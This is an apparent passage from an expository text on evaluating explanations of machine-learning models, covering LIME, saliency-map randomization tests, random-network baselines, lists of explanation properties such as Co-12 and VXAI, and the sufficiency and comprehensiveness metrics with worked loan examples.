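They also compare networks of different depths, using a finer scale of difficulty. For one restricted kind of network, and under an unproven assumption about that scale, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is easier with 6 layers than with 36. The theorem doesn't show a difference between 6 layers and 7, or a depth at which a network stops being interpretable.

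## Why can a convincing explanation be wrong about the model?

People often judge explanations by whether they look right, though none of these formal definitions depends on that. This is unreliable because an explanation comes from both a model and a method that explains it, and either can be at fault. If a heatmap of a photograph highlights something strange, the model may be relying on it, or the method may have highlighted the wrong thing. Even if the heatmap looks sensible, the model may be relying on something it shouldn't, which a bad method failed to show.

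### Huskies, wolves and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier with a known fault to see whether people would notice it. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

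They explained the classifier's answers using LIME, a method they introduced in the same paper. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original, and displays the patches that count most towards the answer. In a photograph of a husky that the classifier had mistaken for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow.

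Snow is an implausible reason for calling an animal a wolf, since most people would look at the head. The explanation is still faithful, because the classifier did rely on the background. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing the explanations, ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing them, only three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned the background. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look.

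The students had no way to check that LIME was right about this classifier. The same heatmap could have come from a good classifier and a faulty method:

| | Classifier relies on the snow | Classifier relies on the head |
|---|---|---|
| **Heatmap highlights the snow** | Faithful, and exposes a bad classifier | Unfaithful, and makes a good classifier look bad |
| **Heatmap highlights the head** | Unfaithful, and hides a bad classifier | Faithful, and shows a sensible classifier |

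A person can tell from a heatmap which row of the table applies, but not which column. Ribeiro and colleagues knew the column only because they had chosen the training photographs and seen the classifier's answers on 60 others. The bottom left cell is the most dangerous because a heatmap that highlights the head gives people no reason to investigate.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why an image classifier from Google rated "electric guitar" as the most likely label for a photograph of an acoustic guitar. LIME highlighted the fretboard. They wrote that this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier, even though the label is wrong, because it shows that the classifier isn't behaving unreasonably. That follows only if LIME is faithful to this classifier. They had tested LIME's faithfulness on simple text classifiers that used at most ten words per prediction, and it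 recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but they also warned that a linear explanation may fail where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested explanation methods without needing to know the correct explanation. A saliency map is a kind of feature attribution, a heatmap that scores each pixel by its importance to the output. They destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its heatmaps changed. If the heatmaps stay the same, they can't have been showing what the network learned.

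One of their tests randomizes the network's weights:

1. Compute the heatmap for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Work down through the network, randomizing more layers each time, until nothing learned remains. For Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, this took 17 stages.
4. Compare each heatmap with the original, both by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

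They also randomized single layers while keeping the others intact, with similar results.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of a set of images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could do this only by memorizing the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. In their example, if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations would reveal nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

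| Method | How it scores pixels | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much a small change in the pixel would change the output | Heatmaps changed substantially, so it passed |
| GradCAM | By combining the outputs of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but with negative values set to zero at each step back through the network | Heatmaps stayed almost the same when the weights were random, so it failed |
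| Guided GradCAM | By multiplying the GradCAM and guided backpropagation scores | Failed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | By multiplying gradients by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a blank image | The signs of the scores changed, but the shape of the object stayed visible |

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data, on the same photographs. Its output looked much like the heatmaps of some saliency methods, especially guided backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector outlines a bird because a bird has edges, but someone who expects an explanation may take the outline as a sign that the network used the bird to make its prediction. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, comment that such methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear"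 whether or not it was true.

The resemblance has a partly mathematical cause. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one small filter across the image. A pixel's gradient in this network depends only on the filter and on which units near the pixel are active. In an area of uniform brightness, the same units are active around each pixel, so the pixels get the same score. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the edge shows up in the heatmap even if the filter is random. The researchers suggest, but don't prove, that deeper networks may behave similarly.

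A four-pixel example shows another problem with methods that multiply by the input. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 are black background and pixels 3 and 4 are part of a white digit. In a linear model, the gradient at each pixel is that pixel's weight.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weights | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Random weights | −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
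| Gradient × input, trained | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient × input, random | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Any weight multiplied by 0 gives 0, so the background stays blank and the digit appears whatever the weights are. The rank correlation between the last two rows is 0.94 if we ignore the signs and −0.33 if we keep them. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar split in Inception v3. The correlation with signs for integrated gradients fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, but the correlation without signs stayed high, and people could still make out the bird. Whether such a method passes therefore depends on how the researcher compares the heatmaps.

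### Reading a pass or a failure

An explanation meant to reflect what a network has learned must change when that learning is removed, so passing these tests is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because a program could pass without explaining anything. For example, it could use the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and paint the resulting noise over the image. Its heatmaps would change completely whenever the weights did.

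Passing the weight test shows only that heatmaps depend on the model's weights in some way, but it is easy to read more into it. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to heatmaps from its own image classifier, finds that they change a good deal, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

Leavitt and Morcos describe further requirements that earlier researchers proposed. If two images differ in one feature and the network classifies them differently, that feature should get a nonzero score. A feature that the network ignores should get zero. Two networks that always give the same outputs should get the same heatmaps. Many saliency methods break at least one of these rules, and those methods might still pass the weight test.

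If a method gives similar results for a trained network and one with random weights, an engineer shouldn't use it to find out what the trained one has learned, but the method hasn't necessarily misdescribed either network. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a network's architecture affects how it processes an image even when its weights are random. A heatmap that ignores the weights might therefore still be informative about the architecture. They describe their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Researchers studying language models later pointed out that a random network also performs a simple computation, which an explanation could describe correctly.

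### Interpretable features in random language models

That argument comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They applied the randomization idea to sparse autoencoders and the automated ratings of their features. They worked with Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

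- the trained model
- a model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights
- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice

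They trained autoencoders on the activity of individual layers and sampled 100 features from each. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of texts fitted that description. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Trained and randomized models were also closer to each other than either was to the control in how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a layer's activity.

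A language model described one feature from a fully randomized model as responding to nouns for people or organizations that have authority over something. The three texts that activated the feature most strongly were about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark, and the active token in each was "Stark". The description can mislead readers into thinking the feature represents an abstract concept, when it apparently responds to a piece of spelling.

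Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract features, and they looked for a number that would show this. They used entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has H = 2. In trained models the average entropy rose in later layers. In randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Only trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. The autoencoders had therefore picked up a real difference between the models, but the average interpretability score didn't show it.

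Heap and colleagues note that entropy is only a rough stand-in for abstractness, because a feature can be active on many tokens without representing anything. They also don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Earlier researchers had found that similar scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and that autoencoders extracted more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues show, for one family of models and one collection of text, that a high average score isn't enough to establish that the features result from learning.

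### A random network as the baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The neuroscientists had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance. With a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

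*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explanations has the same problem and a worse one. In its example, a version of the language model BERT with random weights processes film reviews, and some of its internal activity correlates with whether a review is positive. A standard correction for the number of comparisons would remove most such correlations. The worse problem is that a finding can be far better than chance but no better than what the same method finds in a random network.

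The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical hypothesis and test it against random networks. A researcher first chooses a measure of how well the explanation fits, such as its accuracy. She applies the same method to B randomized copies of the network and counts how many of them, k, fit at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, and the finding is not significant at the usual 5% level.

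The paper applies this to probes, which are small models that researchers train to predict a property from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict a review's sentiment from one layer of BERT, researchers may conclude that the layer represents sentiment.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer does significantly better |
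| Parts of speech | BERT | Layers do better | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Layers do much better | The final layers do significantly better |

The sentiment result, from 1,000 sentences, can't distinguish what BERT learned from what a probe can extract from a scrambled network. But it doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, and the advantage over random networks did grow in later layers.

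The result for places shows why the choice of baseline matters. The random networks in that test kept the trained embeddings, and a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in coordinates from these alone. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Someone who compared the final layer only with guessing would credit the network's layers with geographical information that was already in the embeddings. A baseline with random embeddings would instead test whether the network as a whole, including its embeddings, had learned any geography. The paper recommends that researchers report which baseline they used and why, and give a measure of uncertainty.

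Beating a random network still doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In the paper's example, an input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. To test the explanation that A produces the output, a researcher switches off B and finds that the output is always right. Another researcher, who thinks B produces the output, switches off A and gets the same result. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

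Different experiments show that the network uses both parts. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which wouldn't happen if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 instead likewise rules out the explanation that only A matters. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between competing explanations. Until someone finds them, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

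### Intuition as a source of hypotheses

These results still leave a considerable role for human judgement. The students in the husky experiment recognized the background as a likely fault because they knew something about photographs and how classifiers go wrong. A randomization test could have shown whether LIME's heatmaps depended on the classifier, but not that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. Human judgement also matters because an explanation that nobody can follow fails in its purpose, even if it is perfectly faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts studies of what people understand and exploratory work that looks for hypotheses from its statistical demands.

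Leavitt and Morcos object to intuitions that nobody has checked, though they say an intuitive method is better than an unintuitive one if all else is equal. They think pictures make the problem worse because a striking image makes people feel they understand, whether or not the image is accurate. They want researchers to use such feelings to form hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and to run controlled studies of whether explanations help people.

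One of their examples is a neuron in a text-prediction network whose activity followed the sentiment of the text, which suggested that the network used the neuron to judge sentiment. When other researchers switched the neuron off, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. Like part A in the tiny network, the neuron may still have been doing something that other parts could also do, but the original observation couldn't show that the network depended on it.

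To show how to improve a hypothesis, Leavitt and Morcos start with the claim that neurons which respond to a single feature are the "foundation" of how a network works. Nothing could refute this, because "foundation" is too vague. The claim that such neurons exist is testable, but finding some wouldn't show that the network needs them. A better hypothesis predicts that switching them off will reduce accuracy. The strongest version predicts that switching off neurons that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves in patterns spread over many neurons, and the result that would favour it.

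*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that researchers who intervene on a network's internal parts state testable hypotheses of this kind more often. But their work often still lacks what a real test needs, such as parts that keep the same role, predictable effects and a clear criterion for failure.

The randomization experiments show that an explanation can look right without describing what the model does. For sparse autoencoders, they also show that a high average score doesn't establish that a feature was learned. They don't show that convincing explanations are usually wrong, and the gradient and GradCAM heatmaps passed. The experiments matter to the dispute over labels mainly because they show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful in practice, so one word can't safely stand for both properties. They don't settle how many other properties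 need separate tests.

The husky classifier may have learned to recognize brightness rather than snow. Ribeiro and colleagues counted any mention of snow or the background as the correct insight, but they also report that a light background at the bottom of the image was enough to produce the answer "wolf". A photograph of a husky on pale sand would help to separate the two, since the answer "wolf" would be evidence that the classifier doesn't need snow.

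## Which dimensions have researchers separated?

The randomization experiments separate faithfulness from plausibility. Researchers have proposed many other properties, in lists of two to more than a dozen items. They disagree about which properties to include, and they mean different things by "separate."

Lipton divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can learn from the model. He recognizes three kinds of transparency:

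- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction.
- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as "debts above 30% of income" at one branch of a tree.
- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, a mathematician can prove that training will reach a single solution even on new data. Nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

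A credit model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model with 2,000 simple features is decomposable, but no loan officer could work through it. A model with five features is small enough to work through, but if each feature is a formula combining dozens of account records, nobody can say what that feature's weight means. Lipton uses this kind of case to dispute the claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. Networks often take raw inputs that people understand, while a linear model may need heavily engineered features to predict equally well.

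Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. They can only explain their decisions afterwards, and he warns that such explanations can mislead. For example, universities have attributed admissions decisions to applicants' "leadership" when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination.

*Definitions, Methods, and Applications in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) separates predictive accuracy (how well the model predicts), descriptive accuracy (how well an explanation captures what the model has learned) and relevancy (whether the explanation gives a particular audience useful insight into its problem). For example, a lender's network could predict defaults well even if the lender's explanation of it is wrong. The explanation could also be correct but useless to an applicant because it describes network layers the applicant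 doesn't understand.

Predictive accuracy is a property of the model rather than of its explanations, and most later lists leave it out. Nauta and colleagues exclude it from their review for this reason, and they use the phrase "descriptive accuracy" to explain what they mean by correctness.

### The twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues built the Co-12 list from earlier papers on what makes an explanation good. They tried to include as many of those papers' properties as possible, merged different names for the same idea, and minimized overlap in meaning. The table applies each property to the refused loan.

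| Group | Property | What it describes | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness (faithfulness) | How accurately the explanation reflects what the model does | The letter gives debts as the reason, and the model did rely on debts |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | The letter gives every fact that led to the refusal |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | The lender runs the explanation method twice on one application and gets the same reasons |
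| Content | Continuity (stability) | Whether similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations | A refused applicant who earns £50 less gets nearly the same reasons |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether the explanation shows why this happened and not something else | "With debts below 30% of your income, you would have got the loan" |
| Content | Covariate complexity | How complex the features in the explanation are, and how they interact | The letter refers to "debts" and not to "account factor 17" |
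| Presentation | Compactness | How small the explanation is | The letter gives two reasons, not 40 |
| Presentation | Composition | The format and organization of the explanation | The lender ranks the reasons in a list |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether the explanation includes probabilities, and how accurate they are | The letter includes the model's estimate that she will default |
| User | Context | How relevant the explanation is to the user's needs | The applicant learns what she could change, and an auditor gets figures for all applicants |
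| User | Coherence (plausibility) | How well the explanation fits prior knowledge and beliefs | A loan officer expects debts to matter, and the letter gives debts as the reason |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can interact with the explanation or correct it | The applicant enters a different income online and sees how the reasons change |

The content group covers the information in an explanation, the presentation group covers how the lender conveys it, and the user group covers how well it suits the reader. Nauta and colleagues assigned each property to the group it fits best, but a property can fit more than one. For instance, they put confidence in the presentation group, though a probability is also information.

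Completeness has two parts. *Reasoning-completeness* is how fully an explanation describes the model's internal workings. The lender's one-line rule is fully reasoning-complete because it is the whole model. *Output-completeness* is how fully an explanation accounts for the model's outputs. A surrogate tree that matches the lender's network on 98% of applicants is almost fully output-complete, but it may reveal nothing about how the network computes its outputs.

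Researchers treat the two parts differently. An analyst can calculate how often a tree agrees with a network, but Nauta and colleagues regard reasoning-completeness as more of a design choice, made by picking a type of explanation. They report that researchers often assess it only by qualitative comparison.

### Shorter lists

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, looked for properties that a mathematical formula can describe. They went through five years of papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, followed the citations and searched Google Scholar for the terms they had found. Almost all the formulas fell into four groups:

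- robustness, or how much an explanation changes when the input changes
- faithfulness
- complexity, or how much mental effort the explanation demands, though the formulas mostly measure size
- homogeneity, or whether another property, usually faithfulness, is equally high for different groups of people

Subhash and colleagues overstate what they did when they say that working with exact definitions let them unify the Co-12 properties into four. They set aside properties that only a study with people can measure, which excludes much of the user group. They also mention privacy and uncertainty as further computational properties, but don't analyse them because these already have established measures or are rarely used. Homogeneity, one of the four, isn't on the Co-12 list because Nauta and colleagues put fairness outside their scope. The four are better described as the properties for which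 researchers have published the most formulas.

They also reject plausibility as a property of explanations. An implausible explanation is either unfaithful, which faithfulness already covers, or useful because it exposes a bad model, as the snow heatmap did. This is a good argument against rewarding explanations for plausibility, but it also assumes that plausibility and faithfulness are different.

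In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how to evaluate explainable AI without human participants, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) propose seven desirable properties, or "desiderata". They reviewed 1,459 papers, found 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 types. They then compared earlier researchers' lists of desiderata and kept the properties that were quantifiable in principle. Five are technical, and the other two, parsimony and plausibility, concern how easily people can understand the result.

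| VXAI desideratum | What it requires | Nearest Co-12 properties | Nearest property in Subhash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanation is concise | Compactness, covariate complexity | Complexity |
| Plausibility | It fits human expectations | Coherence, contrastivity, most of context | Rejected |
| Coverage | Every input gets an explanation | None | None |
| Fidelity | It reflects the model's true reasoning | Correctness, completeness | Faithfulness |
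| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations | Continuity | Robustness |
| Consistency | Repeated runs give the same explanation | Part of consistency | None |
| Efficiency | The method is fast and works for many models | None | None |

Dembinsky and colleagues exclude composition, confidence and controllability from the seven properties. They argue that composition is a format, not something to measure, and that controllability requires a user. They treat a confidence score as additional information that would itself need evaluating. These are reasons to leave the properties out of automated tests, but the properties can still affect how good an explanation is. For example, an explanation that lets an applicant correct a wrong income figure is better than one that doesn't.

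Dembinsky and colleagues keep only part of Nauta and colleagues' version of consistency. For explanation methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, that version also requires two models that always give the same outputs to get the same explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because two models can compute the same outputs in different ways. If one lender's model uses income and another's uses a job code that always matches income, they would want the explanations to differ.

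In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) used grounded theory, a method from social science. They collected definitions from 29 papers, grouped them by meaning rather than by name, and looked for relations between the groups. Their list has eight properties of the explanation itself, such as correctness, size and structure, six of the model or the explanation method, and others of the user's experience.

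### Three standards of separateness

When researchers call two properties separate, they may mean any of three things:

- *Different meanings:* the definitions ask different questions.
- *Independent variation:* an explanation could change in one property while the other stays fixed.
- *Statistical independence:* across many real explanations, the score for one property doesn't help to predict the score for the other.

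Different meanings are the easiest to show. For example, whether a letter is short and whether it is true are different questions. All these lists largely meet this standard. Nauta and colleagues explicitly tried to minimize overlap between definitions, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues sorted definitions with the same aim.

However, a single item on the lists often has several meanings. Confidence in the Co-12 list can mean how sure the model is of its prediction or how likely the explanation is to be true. Efficiency in the VXAI list covers both speed and the range of models a method applies to. Continuity in the same list covers both harmless changes to an input and deliberate attempts to manipulate an explanation.

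Researchers also use the term "fidelity" for different properties. One metric that Nauta and colleagues collected under that name measures how often an explanation's predictions agree with the model's, and they class it as output-completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" for correctness and completeness together. Subhash and colleagues use it as a synonym for faithfulness, and report that some authors have used it for robustness. A lender comparing two products by their "fidelity scores" would first have to find out whether the scores measure the same thing.

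### Varying one property at a time

Showing that properties vary independently requires an example in each direction. Suppose the lender's network refused an applicant because of her income, debts, lack of a guarantor and postcode. The lender could send her any of three letters.

| Reasons in the letter | Share of listed reasons that the model used | Share of the model's reasons that the letter lists |
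|---|---|---|
| Income, debts | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Income, debts, guarantor, postcode | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Income, debts, guarantor, postcode, age, job | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The letters with two and four reasons differ only in completeness, and those with four and six differ only in correctness. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues compare correctness and completeness to precision and recall, two standard measures of a classifier's errors that differ in the same way.

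Dembinsky and colleagues accept that such cases are possible in theory but still merge correctness and completeness into fidelity. They argue that a letter with a missing reason and one with an irrelevant reason both misrepresent the model, and that evaluators can hardly measure the two faults separately. This practical difficulty is real, and the table avoids it only by treating the facts the network used as known. But the two faults need different repairs, and an engineer who learns only that a letter scores badly on fidelity can't tell whether to add reasons or remove them.

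For other pairs, a method can have one property without the other, but not the other way round. A method is consistent but not continuous if it gives an applicant the same reasons on every run but gives very different reasons to a nearly identical applicant who earns £10 less. A method can hardly be continuous without being consistent, because if the reasons for a single applicant change greatly from one run to the next, the reasons for two nearly identical applicants will differ greatly too. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that consistency and continuity are connected, since both measure a kind of robustness.

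Homogeneity depends on faithfulness in a similar way. Suppose half the applicants are salaried, half are self-employed, and explanations are faithful for 85% of applicants overall. The rate could be 85% in both groups, or 95% for the salaried and 75% for the self-employed, so homogeneity can vary while average faithfulness stays fixed. If average faithfulness is 100%, however, the groups cannot differ.

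The model itself can also rule out some combinations. The lender's rule from earlier approves applicants without a guarantor only if they earn at least £40,000 and their debts are below 30% of income. Consider two applicants without guarantors:

| | Income | Debts as a share of income | Decision | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | £39,900 | 29.9% | Refused | Income |
| Second applicant | £40,100 | 30.1% | Refused | Debts |

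The applicants are almost identical and get the same decision, so their explanations should be similar to satisfy continuity. But a correct explanation of what each would have to change must name income for one and debts for the other. Subhash and colleagues make the more general point that a faithful explanation of a fast-changing model may also have to change fast. Correctness and continuity remain different properties, but no explanation of this rule can fully satisfy both.

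Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues used independent variation to revise their list of properties. They started with continuity as one property, then noticed that giving similar applicants similar explanations doesn't guarantee that different applicants get different ones. If a lender sends every rejected applicant the sentence "You did not meet our criteria", its explanations have perfect continuity but don't distinguish one refusal from another. The researchers therefore added separability, the requirement that different cases get different explanations. Nauta and colleagues put that requirement under contrastivity, and Dembinsky and colleagues mention a similar one under plausibility.

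Dembinsky and colleagues give two further examples. A heatmap that highlights an entire photograph is complete, since it includes every relevant pixel, but it isn't concise and is probably incorrect. An explanation that names the same concept for every input is consistent, continuous and concise, but is unlikely to be correct or complete. The second example separates consistency, continuity and conciseness from correctness and completeness, but it doesn't separate the first three from each other, because the explanation has all of them.

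A full check that the properties on a list vary independently would test every pair in both directions. The Co-12 list has 66 pairs, the VXAI list 21 and Subhash and colleagues' list six. None of these groups built its list this way. On each list, some important pairs, such as correctness and plausibility, vary independently, while others don't, or do so only partly.

### Correlations between scores

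Nauta and colleagues derived their list from definitions, Subhash and colleagues from formulas, and Dembinsky and colleagues from metrics and earlier lists. None of them used statistical data. Dembinsky and colleagues designed their desiderata to be "as independent from each other as possible", but they ran no experiments and left future researchers to find out when metrics agree or conflict.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also noticed that most papers on the subject, among those they found in October 2022, stated that properties trade off against one another but didn't quantify the trade-offs. They knew of one study that had found conflicts between some of the properties, but it didn't use explanations generated by XAI methods. Their proposed framework comes from research on recommender systems, where researchers have used it with structural equation modelling, a statistical technique, to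 estimate how different aspects of a user's experience affect one another.

Measuring whether properties are independent is hard because the same metric can measure several of them. Of the 29 automated metrics that Nauta and colleagues list, ten can measure more than one Co-12 property. Incremental deletion, which removes features one at a time in order of their supposed importance and records how the output changes, can measure correctness, output-completeness and compactness. An evaluator who used a single incremental-deletion score for all three would find a perfect correlation, but only because the scores were identical. In the VXAI list, nine of the 41 types of metric contribute to more than one desideratum.

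The result would also depend on which models the researchers chose. If every classifier in the sample recognizes animals by their heads, faithful heatmaps will tend to look plausible, and the two scores will be correlated. Adding classifiers that rely on snow will weaken the correlation, even though the definitions of faithfulness and plausibility stay the same.

Properties therefore don't have to be statistically independent to be worth testing separately. Height and weight are correlated, but a doctor who needs to know a patient's weight still uses scales. A strong correlation could let an evaluator replace a laborious test with an easier one, as long as the new models resembled those in the original sample.

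### Twelve, seven or another number

There is no principled reason to count exactly twelve or seven properties. The counts differ partly because researchers choose different scopes. Nauta and colleagues exclude the time a method takes because it doesn't directly affect explanation quality, while Dembinsky and colleagues include it for practical reasons. Subhash and colleagues include differences between groups of people because they consider fairness crucial to explanation quality.

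The number also depends on how finely researchers divide the properties. Nauta and colleagues would have thirteen if they counted the two parts of completeness separately, and Dembinsky and colleagues would have eight if they hadn't merged correctness and completeness. Counting separately every property that can vary independently would lengthen the Co-12 list further. Consistency, for instance, would become two properties, because a method can repeat its results perfectly and still give different explanations for two models with the same outputs.

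Nauta and colleagues present their list as combining earlier work. Dembinsky and colleagues say that others may add to theirs. The Co-12 names all begin with "co", which makes them easy to remember but doesn't show that the list is complete.

All four lists include an explanation's faithfulness, size and stability under small changes. These three are therefore the safest choices for a minimal evaluation. The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent studies would be, because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues and Dembinsky and colleagues both drew on the Co-12 list, and Subhash and colleagues compared their own list with it.

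## How is each dimension measured?

Programs can measure faithfulness, size and stability without human ratings. Dembinsky and colleagues sort these automated metrics by what the program needs. It can measure size from the explanation alone, but to check whether a surrogate agrees with a model, it also needs the model's outputs. Most tests of faithfulness feed the model altered inputs, and a few alter the model itself. An auditor who can query a lender's model but can't retrain it can't use the tests that alter the model.

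In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of approving a loan. R is the set of features listed in the explanation.

### Keeping or removing the named features

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put eight metrics of faithfulness into a common notation. Two of them, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 for models that process text, suit any explanation that names a set of features:

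sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R removed)

Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the model receives only the features named in the explanation. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because a small fall means that those features are nearly enough to support the output. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those features are removed, and a higher value is better because a large fall means that the model depends on them.

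Here is a constructed example. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant the score

s = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.5bc

where a is 1 if she has a guarantor, b is 1 if she has a good income, c is 1 if she has a steady job, and each is 0 otherwise. A guarantor adds 0.3. A good income and a steady job add 0.5, but only together. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. An applicant with all three has s(1,1,1) = 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.9.

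A loan expert expects the guarantor to be the reason for the high score, so the expected set is {a}. The table shows scores for four possible explanations. Size is the number of features in the explanation. Overlap is the number of features in both the explanation and the expected set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Features named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Size | Overlap with {a} |
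|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.9 − s(1,0,0) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − s(0,1,1) = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| {b} | 0.9 − s(0,1,0) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − s(1,0,1) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 1 | 0/2 = 0 |
| {b, c} | 0.9 − s(0,1,1) = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − s(1,0,0) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 2 | 0/3 = 0 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.9 − s(1,1,1) = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − s(0,0,0) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 3 | 1/3 |

{a} beats {b} on sufficiency, because a guarantor raises the score on its own, while a good income raises it only when combined with a steady job. {b} beats {a} on comprehensiveness, because removing the income also cancels the effect of the job. Both calculations are correct about the model, which raises doubt about whether faithfulness is one property.

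An explanation that lists every feature gets the best result on both metrics without singling any out. Its sufficiency is 0 for any model, since keeping every feature leaves the input unchanged. An evaluator can prevent this by comparing only explanations of the same size, but the two metrics may still conflict. Among the three possible pairs of features, {b, c} has the best sufficiency (0.3, against 0.5 for the others) and the worst comprehensiveness (0.5, against 0.8).

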